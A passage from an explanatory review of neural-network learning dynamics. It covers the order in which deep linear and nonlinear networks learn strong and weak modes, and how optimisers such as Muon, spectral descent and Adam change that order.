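Simulations with 3,000 inputs closely matched the formula. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that a strong dominant direction improves generalisation if it is aligned with the task. However, much of the improvement in the last column comes from dividing by a larger output variance. At c = 0.3, the error before this division falls only from 0.67 to 0.63, while the output variance rises from 1 to 2.8. For g below 3, the undivided error would rise slightly.

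Depth doesn't affect this final result. When its weights start small, the student ends at the smallest map that fits the data, as a single matrix starting at zero would.

### When a first gradient step helps

Bhandarkar and Hanin's one-step analysis, described in the section on width and depth, uses the same kind of inputs, with noisy outputs. They prove that ridge regression on the hidden features after the step gives the ordinary ridge predictions multiplied by a constant of at least 1.

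Multiplying everything by the same constant can help because the penalty shrinks directions with little input variance the most. The multiplication restores the directions with large variance, while the others stay reduced. This lowers the error if the signal lies along the dominant direction, but it also amplifies any noise that the penalty has not removed.

For noise variance σ², the step is guaranteed to beat the best ordinary ridge regression when

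(1 + gr)² / (g(1 + g)(1 − r)²) < c²/σ² < (1 + gr)³ / (g(1 + g)(1 − r)³)

The lower limit requires enough signal along the dominant direction. The upper limit ensures that a penalty is useful. Without a penalty, the constant is 1 and the step changes nothing. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the step may also help above the upper limit.

With five inputs per example and g = 10, the condition holds for c²/σ² between 0.13 and 0.48. If the noise variance is 1, the cosine c must be at least 0.36, so the teacher must lie within about 69° of the dominant direction. With g = 1, the lower limit rises to 1.13, which no teacher can reach at that noise level because c can't exceed 1. As g increases, the lower limit falls towards r²/(1 − r)², which is 0.06 here, so a very strong dominant direction helps even if the teacher is only weakly aligned with it.

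As with white inputs, the step never helps if the teacher is perpendicular to the dominant direction. In both cases, ordinary ridge regression with a penalty equal to the noise variance gives the lowest error.

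## Check which optimiser is used

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Under gradient descent, a network learns strong modes faster, but some popular optimisers rescale the gradient and remove this advantage, so the same network can learn the same modes in a different order.

### Muon and spectral gradient descent

Muon, introduced in 2024, is an optimiser for weight matrices. *To Use or not to Use Muon* lists the language model DeepSeek-V4 among the systems trained with it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* that Muon is nearly twice as fast as Adam, the long-standing default for language models.

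At each step, Muon uses momentum to combine a matrix's current gradient with its recent ones. It then splits the result into modes and sets every nonzero singular value, which measures a mode's strength, to 1. Modes of strength 6 and 0.1 therefore both end up with strength 1, so the update keeps their directions but loses the information about which was stronger. An exact decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with a few matrix multiplications.

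Theorists usually study a simpler version, spectral gradient descent, which has no momentum and uses the exact decomposition.

### Every mode grows at the same speed

Suppose the student is aligned with the data and, as before, a and b are the lengths of a mode's incoming and outgoing weights. The gradient for the first matrix contains this mode with strength b·|ŝ − ab|, and the gradient for the second contains it with strength a·|ŝ − ab|. Spectral descent replaces both with 1, so only the sign of the error remains:

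da/dt = sign(ŝ − ab)

db/dt = sign(ŝ − ab)

The sign is 1 while the mode is too weak, −1 when it is too strong and 0 when it is exactly right. With a = b = √s, the product rule gives a growth rate of 2√s · sign(ŝ − s). Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, absorb the 2 into the unit of time and obtain

ds/dt = √s · sign(ŝ − s)

This means that √s rises at a constant speed of ½ until it reaches √ŝ:

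s(t) = (√ε + t/2)², up to the time t = 2(√ŝ − √ε)

The data strength ŝ sets where a mode stops growing but not how fast it grows. All modes therefore grow together, and the weakest finish first because they have the least growing to do. There is also no long plateau at the start. Cutting the starting strength from 0.001 to one millionth delays every mode by only 0.06.

*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) derives this behaviour for any number of matrices. When the weights start very small, a mode's finishing time is proportional to ŝ^(1/L) for L matrices, so adding matrices brings the finishing times closer together. In the running example, the strongest teacher mode takes 3.6 times as long as the strongest noise mode with one matrix, 1.9 times with two and 1.4 times with four. Under gradient descent, adding matrices moves the finishing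 times further apart.

Assuming that the weights start aligned again only simplifies the analysis. Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, trained two-matrix models from small random weights and found that the directions align early, after which the modes grow uniformly and the weak ones finish first. They also point out that with fixed-size steps, training can't diverge, however large the learning rate, but it can't settle either, because each strength keeps jumping back and forth across its target. Halving the learning rate at every step solves this once the weights are aligned and close to the target.

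### The noise is complete before the signal

The table gives the formula's results for the running example, with two matrices and a starting strength of 0.001. Its unit of time differs from the t/τ used in earlier sections, so only the order and the proportions are comparable.

| Mode | Strength ŝ in the data | Share of ŝ at t = 1 | At 2 | At 3 | Fully learned at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 6 | 6.12 | 5% | 17% | 38% | 4.89 |
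| Teacher, 4 | 4.19 | 7% | 25% | 56% | 4.03 |
| Teacher, 2 | 2.37 | 12% | 45% | 99% | 3.02 |
| Strongest noise | 1.71 | 17% | 62% | 100% | 2.55 |

Under spectral descent, the student fits all 47 noise modes before it finishes a single teacher mode. The test error dips from 1 to 0.95 at t = 0.89, climbs to about 1.34 at t = 2.3 as the student fits the noise, and falls to 0.93 as it completes the strong teacher modes. Early stopping is almost useless here because no earlier point is noticeably better than the end of training. Gradient descent reaches a test error of 0.085 on the same network and 0.47 on a single matrix. Spectral descent does worse than either because it starts by giving each noise mode as much strength as each teacher mode.

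Network size also matters again. The next table lists the lowest test error reached at any time during training, assuming that narrow student networks hold the strongest data modes.

| Hidden width | Gradient descent | Spectral descent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.080 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.084 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.085 | 0.93 |

Spectral descent fits noise with the extra hidden units before it finishes learning the signal, so the claim that test error depends mainly on the task holds only for some optimisers.

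These figures are for training without momentum and with full batches, so every step uses all 100 examples. Momentum alone may not change much. In simulations by Vasudeva and colleagues, Muon with a momentum of 0.9 still learned the modes at similar rates. Small batches are a more serious complication.

### A telltale pixel and unseen pairings

Spectral descent can also change what a network relies on when the labels have no noise. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath added one bright pixel to each training image of a handwritten digit, at a position that indicated the digit. A network could classify these images by the digit's shape, the pixel or both. They trained a small convolutional network with either Muon or stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small batches, and tested it on digits without the pixel.

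At the default brightness, the SGD network relied on the digit alone for longer than the Muon network and reached a higher peak accuracy. When the pixel pointed to the wrong digit, the SGD network still mostly followed the shape, while the Muon network mostly followed the pixel. Making the pixel brighter reversed the ranking. The linear theory suggests that this happens because SGD learns the strongest feature first, and brightness strengthens the pixel feature. This order keeps the network from relying on the pixel until the pixel becomes the stronger feature, at which point the network learns it first. The pattern persisted when only 95 or 90 per cent of the training images had the pixel.

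The routing task uses a purely linear network with seven input sources and seven output sources. Each input source has its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network must turn each number into a fixed output vector, whichever source it comes from. Every source has its own weights, but all share one 64 by 64 hidden matrix. Training covers only 14 of the 49 pairings of input and output sources.

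Both optimisers fitted the 14 pairings perfectly. SGD also produced the right outputs for the 35 unseen ones, and its hidden matrix had only about four sizeable modes, one for each number. Spectral descent failed on the unseen pairings, and its hidden matrix had many more modes. The difference again comes from growth rates. A hidden connection that serves all the pairings receives updates from all of them, so under gradient descent it outgrows connections that serve only one. Spectral descent removes this advantage by setting the singular values to 1.

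A similar test on a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, was less conclusive. The task was to continue number sequences that move around a cycle in fixed steps. SGD generalised to an unseen step size and Muon did not, but SGD lost its advantage when the network included layer normalisation or feed-forward layers, both standard in language models.

### How batch noise restores the order

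Jacobs and Burkholz reply that large models train on small batches, and that the noise this adds to the gradient restores the order in which the strongest structure is learned first. Batch noise averages out under gradient descent, leaving the expected step unchanged, but it changes the expected step under spectral descent because taking the sign is a nonlinear operation.

Consider a mode whose remaining error is ŝ − s, and suppose batch noise with standard deviation n is added before the sign is taken. If the error is three times n, the sign is almost always right and the average step is 0.997, practically the same as without noise. If the error is only a tenth of n, the sign is positive 54 per cent of the time and negative 46 per cent, so the average step is 0.08. If the error is a fifth of n, the average step is 0.16. Doubling a small error doubles the average step, which is how gradient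 descent behaves. In general, the expected growth is

ds/dt = √s · erf((ŝ − s)/(n√2))

where erf is a smooth S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and is nearly a straight line around zero. When the noise is large, a further change in the unit of time gives

ds/dt = √s · (ŝ − s)

Strong modes now grow faster than weak ones, but the difference is smaller than under gradient descent, where the first factor is s instead of √s. In the running example, the three teacher modes reach half their strength at times 0.70, 0.85 and 1.12, and the strongest noise mode does so at 1.31. The lowest test error is about 0.20, compared with 0.93 without batch noise and 0.085 under gradient descent. This calculation uses the average step and leaves out random fluctuations around it.

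Depth strengthens the effect. With L matrices the factor √s becomes s^(1−1/L), which approaches the s of two-matrix gradient descent as L grows.

Jacobs and Burkholz assume that the noise shrinks with the square root of the training loss and is equally strong in every direction, so that the approximation holds throughout training. Real batch noise is concentrated in a few directions, which may be why their simulations learn the modes in a clearer sequence than their formula predicts. They trained 10 by 10 matrices on 2,000 examples from a teacher with five modes. Full-batch Muon learned the five modes together, while Muon with one example per batch learned them one after another, with or without momentum. The simulations tracked only the teacher's modes, so they don't show how much label noise the student would have learned.

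Batch noise can also change the final solution when there are too few examples to determine it. Jacobs and Burkholz trained a network of 20 diagonal matrices on 40 examples of a task with 100 inputs, only five of which mattered. Full-batch sign descent, which is equivalent to spectral descent for diagonal matrices, fitted the examples with a solution spread over many inputs. With one example per batch, or with artificial noise added to the gradient, it recovered the five inputs. With only two matrices, noise helped, but sign descent still did not recover the exact solution.

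For large networks, the evidence is indirect. Jacobs and Burkholz trained an image transformer on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using Muon and batches of 256 to 6,144 images. They measured the effective rank of the weight matrices, roughly the number of modes with appreciable strength. Smaller batches gave lower effective ranks at every learning rate they tried, and larger batches tended to lower the accuracy. In the matrix that controls attention between parts of an image, effective rank rose by about 42 per cent from the smallest batch to the largest.

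In a language model with 162 million weights, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6 per cent at a fixed learning rate and 0.3 per cent when the learning rate grew with the batch. Accuracy fell from 40.8 to 40.2 per cent in the first case and stayed the same in the second. In both the image and language experiments, larger batches also meant fewer updates, so noise was not the only thing that changed. A lower final rank is consistent with strong-first learning, but it does not show the order in which the network learned.

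The pixel and routing experiments count against this reply, because Muon and spectral descent behaved differently from SGD even though the batches were already small (64 images for the pixel task and 14 examples for the routing task). Small batches may therefore restore part of the order, but not enough of it for every task. The routing batches always contained one example of each trained pairing, which probably made them less noisy than random batches of the same size.

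### When the weak modes are the ones that matter

Learning all modes at the same speed is an advantage if the weak modes are rare signal instead of noise. Vasudeva and colleagues analyse a classification task in which some classes are much rarer than others. The strength of each class's mode in C is proportional to the frequency of the class, so gradient descent learns common classes first, while spectral descent learns all classes at the same speed. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that if the rarest class is rare enough, spectral descent has the lower error averaged over classes, and that the gap grows at least in proportion to time until spectral descent has fitted that class. Both methods end at the same solution, so spectral descent is only better if training stops early. The proof uses the true averages over all possible data, which contain no noise modes to overfit.

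Their experiments are consistent with this. On coloured digits where colour predicted the digit 99 per cent of the time, Muon learned to classify the exceptions sooner than comparable optimisers. In small language models trained on children's stories, Muon improved faster than SGD and Adam on both rare and frequent words.

Wang and colleagues looked for the part of a language model where Muon helps most. In a model with 160 million weights, the validation loss after 10,000 steps was 3.92 with Adam and 3.57 with Muon. Using Muon only for the feed-forward layers and the attention matrices that carry content gave 3.59, nearly the whole improvement. Using it only for the matrices that determine where attention goes gave 3.89. Earlier research had found that the content-carrying parts store facts, roughly as a sum of modes with one for each fact. Facts that are rare in the training text then form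 weak modes. In a separate test of factual knowledge, Muon learned the rare facts better than Adam.

These results are consistent with the running example, where most of the modes are noise. With 100 times as many examples, a fully trained student would have an error of only about 0.009, so the order of learning would hardly affect the final result, and learning weak modes faster would mostly help. Which optimiser is better depends on whether the weak modes in the data are mostly signal or mostly noise.

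### Adam

Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. Without running averages, Adam becomes sign descent, in which every weight moves by the same amount at each step. For networks of diagonal matrices, sign descent follows the same equations as spectral descent, so it too no longer learns strong modes before weak ones.

There is no comparable formula for full matrices. Adam rescales individual weights, but a mode usually spreads over many of them. Rotating the inputs can change what Adam learns first, while it only rotates the path that gradient descent and spectral descent take. In a related result for a one-layer model, Wang and colleagues prove that Muon learns common and rare classes evenly whichever vectors represent them, whereas Adam's errors can differ greatly between classes for some choices of vectors.

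*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares Adam with gradient descent on a two-layer nonlinear network. In its data, one class forms a single cluster and the other forms two, so the best boundary between them is bent. The paper proves that gradient descent learns a straight boundary based on one input, while sign descent learns a bent boundary that uses both informative inputs. A bent boundary of this kind makes fewer errors under further conditions on the clusters. Adam also outperformed SGD on six data sets with misleading features. The paper adds that a preference for simple solutions can help when the test data resemble the training data.

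When Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, Adam did better than Muon on the hardest group of examples. In the pixel experiment, however, Adam could do worse than SGD, as Muon did. Someone training with Adam therefore can't assume that the network will learn the strongest modes first, or that all modes will grow at the same rate. To check, they can plot uᵢᵀWvᵢ for each data mode, as in the earlier check for rich and lazy training, using the batch size and learning rate intended for the real training.

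## Judge how far the account holds for nonlinear networks

Practical networks apply a nonlinear function in every hidden layer. The modes of C then no longer have separate equations, so the formulas for learning times and test error don't apply. Nonlinear networks could still learn strong structure before weak structure and noise, and their lowest test error could still depend much more on the task than on network size. The evidence is better for the order of learning than for the small effect of size.

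### The same tasks with nonlinear units

Lampinen and Ganguli repeated their simulations with leaky ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and multiply negative ones by a small factor. They used networks with one or three hidden layers and teachers with one or three modes. The errors again fell in stages. When the signal was strong, the test error then levelled off before rising as the networks fitted the noise.

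The rise began earlier than in linear networks, especially with three hidden layers. Lampinen and Ganguli think this is probably because noise modes can "stow away" on signal modes that the network has already learned. A linear network learns each noise mode only after that mode's own weights have grown from their tiny starting values.

Leaky ReLU networks can fit some of the noise in the training outputs sooner than linear networks can. A leaky ReLU unit that has learned to respond to a signal v·x also responds to its size, |v·x|. Two such units with opposite incoming weights can cancel the v·x part and leave only |v·x|. If |v·x| happens to correlate with the noise, the network can fit some of that noise by changing only the outgoing weights, which change quickly because the incoming weights are already large.

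The teachers in these simulations were still linear, so the results show that the stages also appear when nonlinear units learn a linear pattern, as in Saxe and colleagues' earlier tanh simulation. They give little evidence about patterns that no linear map can represent.

### Larger networks did better

Advani and Saxe made both the teacher and the student nonlinear. The lowest test error during training kept falling as the student grew, even when the student was much larger than the teacher and had many more hidden units than training examples. In the linear example, by contrast, extra width slightly raised the lowest error. They conclude that bigger networks are better in their setting and that the only drawback is the extra computation.

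They also found that training for too long did the most damage when the student's complexity matched the size of the training set, and that both smaller and larger students did better. Simulations on MNIST showed qualitatively similar behaviour.

To explain why larger networks do better after long training, Advani and Saxe analyse a student network whose first layer is random and fixed. The hidden units then have the same role as the inputs in the earlier section on correlated inputs, and the same frozen directions appear when there are more hidden units than examples.

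For instance, suppose the hidden units behaved like independent random inputs and there were 300 training examples. With 300 hidden units, the smallest eigenvalues λ would be close to zero, where overfitting is worst. With 1,200 hidden units, 900 directions would stay frozen and the other 300 would have λ of at least 0.25.

This explains why overtraining does less harm in a large network, but not why the lowest error also falls as the network grows. One possibility is that each extra nonlinear unit lets the network represent new functions, whereas widening a linear network beyond a certain point adds none. Another is that a wide layer averages out the randomness of its starting weights, as Bordelon and Pehlevan found in linear networks that did not start from small weights.

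### How nonlinear networks leave the first plateau

A network of smooth units such as tanh is nearly linear while its weights are very small. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) uses this to calculate how long the first plateau lasts. The theory covers networks with one output and smooth activation functions that are zero at zero and have a positive slope there. These include tanh and two functions common in modern networks, GELU and SiLU, but not ReLU, which has a kink at zero.

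Rawal and DeWeese show that the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers, which stays constant in a linear network, drifts in a nonlinear one at a rate that depends on

zσ′(z) − σ(z)

where σ is the activation function and z is a unit's input. For tanh, this expression is about −0.0007 at z = 0.1 and −0.34 at z = 1. The layers therefore stay nearly balanced while the signals are small, and the linear analysis remains accurate until the network leaves the saddle.

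The length of the plateau depends on how many layers start small. Suppose the first r layers start at scale ε and the rest at a scale of about 1. Here ε measures the weights of one layer, not the strength of a whole mode.

| Layers that start small | Length of the plateau grows as | Effect of a start ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constant | Almost none |
| 2 | log(1/ε) | Adds a fixed amount |
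| 3 | 1/ε | 10 times as long |
| 4 | 1/ε² | 100 times as long |

These are the laws for deep linear networks, with the total number of layers replaced by the number that start with small weights. A ten-layer network in which only two layers start with small weights therefore has a short plateau.

The plateau's duration is also inversely proportional to Γ, the length of the average of yx over the data. With one output, C has a single row and therefore a single mode, and Γ is the strength of that mode divided by the number of examples. So the rule from linear networks that waiting time is proportional to 1/ŝ still holds here.

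Rawal and DeWeese tested the rule on images from MNIST and CIFAR10, with both artificial targets and class labels. For each kind of target, they used one measurement on MNIST to set the unknown constant. The theory then closely predicted the escape times in the other conditions, including those on CIFAR10. The predictions also held for gradient descent on small batches.

### Several features can rise together

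The same theory limits what "strongest first" can mean. Rawal and DeWeese consider a teacher whose single output is the sum of several nonlinear features, each responding to a different input direction. They prove that during its first escape, the network grows along one combined direction, and its overlaps with the features grow together in fixed proportions rather than one at a time.

With white inputs and three features at right angles, with strengths 6, 4 and 2, the overlaps grow together in the ratio 6:4:2. In the running example, the network has 50 outputs and learns the teacher modes with these strengths one after another. The difference comes from the number of outputs, because a linear network with one output also has only one mode to learn. Rawal and DeWeese leave networks with several outputs as an open question, so their proof does not yet cover the case where a linear network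 learns in stages.

Two equally strong features with opposite signs also partly cancel in the average of yx if their input directions are similar. When the directions are 30° apart, the first plateau lasts about 2.7 times as long as when they are 90° apart, although neither feature is weaker. Across 18 conditions, Γ predicted escape times with an average error of 0.8 per cent, compared with 38 per cent when using only the strongest feature and 49 per cent when adding up the separate strengths.

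ReLU networks need a different analysis. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies the directions along which gradient descent leaves the saddle at zero. In the best such direction, the largest singular value of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other, so it is at least twice as large from the sixteenth layer on. This is much weaker than the result for linear networks, where every weight matrix leaves the saddle with a single mode. The proof covers only the first escape, and a sequence of later saddles remains a conjecture.

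### Simple solutions before complicated ones

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) extend the account of stepwise learning beyond the first escape from a saddle. Their framework covers fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks. They call a solution simple if it needs few hidden units, where a unit is a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head. During training, linear networks learn solutions of increasing rank, and other networks use more and more units.

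A wide nonlinear network can behave exactly like a narrow one. Suppose each unit adds aσ(w·x) to the output, with σ(0) = 0. If a and w are both zero, their gradients are zero too, so gradient descent never switches the unit on. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they continue to act as one. The wide network's gradient is therefore also zero at the narrow network's best solution, and that point is a saddle if using another unit would lower the error.

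In practice, the weights are only close to such an arrangement. Training then stays near a narrow solution for a while before another unit separates from the rest. For this to happen, training must start near one of these arrangements. Small initial weights meet this condition because every unit is almost off.

Learning solutions with few units first does not guarantee learning the strongest signal first. A single unit may fit noise as easily as signal, so this ordering does not by itself keep the test error low. In the linear model, the test error stays low because the data meet an additional condition, that recoverable teacher modes are stronger than every noise mode.

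### Patterns that correlations cannot reveal

Some nonlinear patterns have no correlation with any individual input. Consider three independent inputs that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the output

y = x₁ + 3x₂x₃

The product x₂x₃ accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in y and x₁ for 10 per cent. But the average of yx is (1, 0, 0), because neither x₂ nor x₃ alone helps predict y. A nonlinear network that can represent both terms therefore learns x₁ first if its weights start small enough.

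If the data included the product as a fourth input, the average of yx would be (1, 0, 0, 3), and Γ would rise from 1 to about 3.2. The network would then learn both terms together, in roughly a third of the time. So even when the inputs are white, a pattern's effective strength depends on how the data represent it.

*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) studies the extreme case, sparse parity, in which the output is the product of k of the D inputs. If we know which inputs matter, a network needs only about k hidden units, however large D is. Finding those inputs is much harder, because the gradient carries only weak information about them, and a learner that measures the gradient too coarsely gets none.

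For a two-layer network, Singh and colleagues find that a learner needs an effective width of about

D^(k−1) · τ²

where τ is the error in the gradient measurements. Effective width counts how many really different responses the hidden units produce, so ten copies of one unit count once. Averaging over N fresh examples makes τ² about 1/N, so the product of effective width and number of examples has to reach about D^(k−1). For a parity of three inputs among 100, that is 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithms. With ten times the effective width, a network needs a tenth as many examples.

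In a parity task, extra hidden units help the network *find* a pattern that a few units could represent, whereas in the linear model, units beyond the number of teacher modes only let the network fit noise. This difference does not directly contradict the claim about test error, which does not account for training time. But with limited time or data, a narrow network may never learn enough to reach a useful stopping point.

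Singh and colleagues assume an idealised learner and approximate the step from gradient errors to numbers of examples. In their experiments on parities of three out of 5 to 11 inputs, the total effective width used during training grew roughly as D², as predicted. With ten inputs, more effective width kept shortening the time needed to fit the training data, but beyond a certain point it no longer shortened the time needed to do well on new data. They suggest that the output layer then fits the examples so quickly that little error remains to train the first layer.

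Strength still matters among patterns of equal difficulty. In the parity experiment by Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, the network learned the more frequent tasks first.

### The average answer comes first

Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, examine the start of training, when networks give roughly the average of the correct outputs, whatever the input. In a task with ten equally common classes, a network would first assign each class a probability of 10 per cent. Rubruck and colleagues prove this for deep linear networks with bias terms, which act like an extra input that is always 1, and observe it in convolutional networks trained on image tasks. People who learned a similar category task over three days also relied on the average answer early on.

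The linear theory accounts for this. If 100 examples are split into ten equal classes, and each example has its own input direction of length 1 plus a constant input of 1, the matrix C has one mode of strength 31.8, which gives the average answer, and nine of strength 3.16, which tell the classes apart. The first mode is stronger because the constant input appears in every example, so its contributions to C add up.

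However, a network with a single weight matrix would also learn the average first here, because the inputs vary 101 times as much along the shared direction as along any other. The observation fits the account but does not show that depth causes this order of learning.

The average is the simplest statistic of the data. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) argues that networks learn statistics in order of complexity, with means and pairwise correlations before relationships among many variables. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) makes a similar case for language models.

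### Modes in the weights of trained networks

In his 2026 thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis follows the singular values of the weight matrices themselves, using experiments first reported in 2024. He trained a convolutional network to classify images, a UNet to generate them, an LSTM to recognise speech and a transformer to model language.

In all four, the largest singular values grew disproportionately fast, and the effective rank of most matrices fell during training. Yunis also removed the weaker half of the modes from every matrix except the last. The networks performed almost as well as before, so their performance depended mostly on the stronger modes.

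These results resemble the linear theory, but the mechanism appears to differ. The rich-get-richer growth in deep linear networks depends on each weight matrix's output directions aligning with the next matrix's input directions. In the four practical networks, Yunis found only weak alignment between neighbouring layers. This alignment appeared among the strongest modes shortly after training began and then faded.

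Weight decay, a penalty that continually shrinks the weights, may be part of the explanation. Stronger weight decay lowered the effective rank further, until the weights collapsed. Yunis suggests that training preserves the few modes that reduce the error most, while the penalty shrinks the others. That would produce a low rank even if the network had not learned the modes in order of strength.

Alignment was stronger in a simpler fully connected network. Its middle layers aligned and stayed aligned without weight decay when the labels were true, but the alignment appeared and then vanished when the labels were random. The linear account may therefore describe some nonlinear networks better than others.

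### Defining "strongest" without fixed modes

In a deep linear network, the data's modes stay fixed, so we can list them and their strengths before training starts. In a nonlinear network, the output layer learns from correlations between the outputs and the *hidden features*. These features change as the earlier layers learn, so a pattern that is uncorrelated with the outputs at the start can become correlated with them later.

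"Strongest first" therefore needs a new measure of strength. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* summarises the theory of infinitely wide networks, which offers one candidate. Such a network stays in the lazy regime, where a fixed function called the kernel describes how training on one input changes the output for another. The kernel's eigenvalues determine how fast the network learns each pattern. They depend on the inputs and the architecture but not on the labels, so the order in which the network learns patterns is closer to that of a single weight matrix than to that of a deep linear network.

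The table compares this measure with the others.

| Measure | Can one calculate it before training? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the average of yx (Rawal and DeWeese) | Yes | Covers only the first escape, with one output |
| Kernel eigenvalues | Yes | Ignore the labels and any change in features |
| Complexity of the statistics | Partly | Does not rank patterns of equal complexity |
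| Number of hidden units needed (Zhang, Saxe and Latham) | Only for simple tasks | Does not separate signal from noise |
| Effective width needed to find the pattern (Singh and colleagues) | For known families such as parity | Hard to estimate for ordinary data |
| Singular values of the weights (Yunis) | No | Describe what the network has learned, not what the data contain |

Testing the account requires a measure of strength that is fixed before training. If "strong" means whatever the network learns first, no experiment could contradict the claim. The network also has to start from small weights in every layer and train by gradient descent, since optimisers such as Muon can change the order even in a linear network. If the network then regularly learned weaker patterns before stronger ones, the account would be wrong about the order. Share of output variance already fails as a measure,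 because the network in the example above learns the 10 per cent term before the 90 per cent term.

The claim that test error depends more on the task than on network size should be tested separately, by training networks of many widths on the same task with a learning rate suited to each width. If the lowest test error changed greatly with width, that would be evidence against the claim, provided that even the narrowest network could represent the task. Advani and Saxe's simulations are already evidence against the strict version of the claim, that size makes no difference, but they are consistent with a weaker version, that extra size does no harm.

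The explanation for low test error could also fail even if nonlinear networks learn the strongest structure first. The larger image networks that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained reached their lowest test error only after fitting every random label, so early stopping cannot explain why these networks did well.
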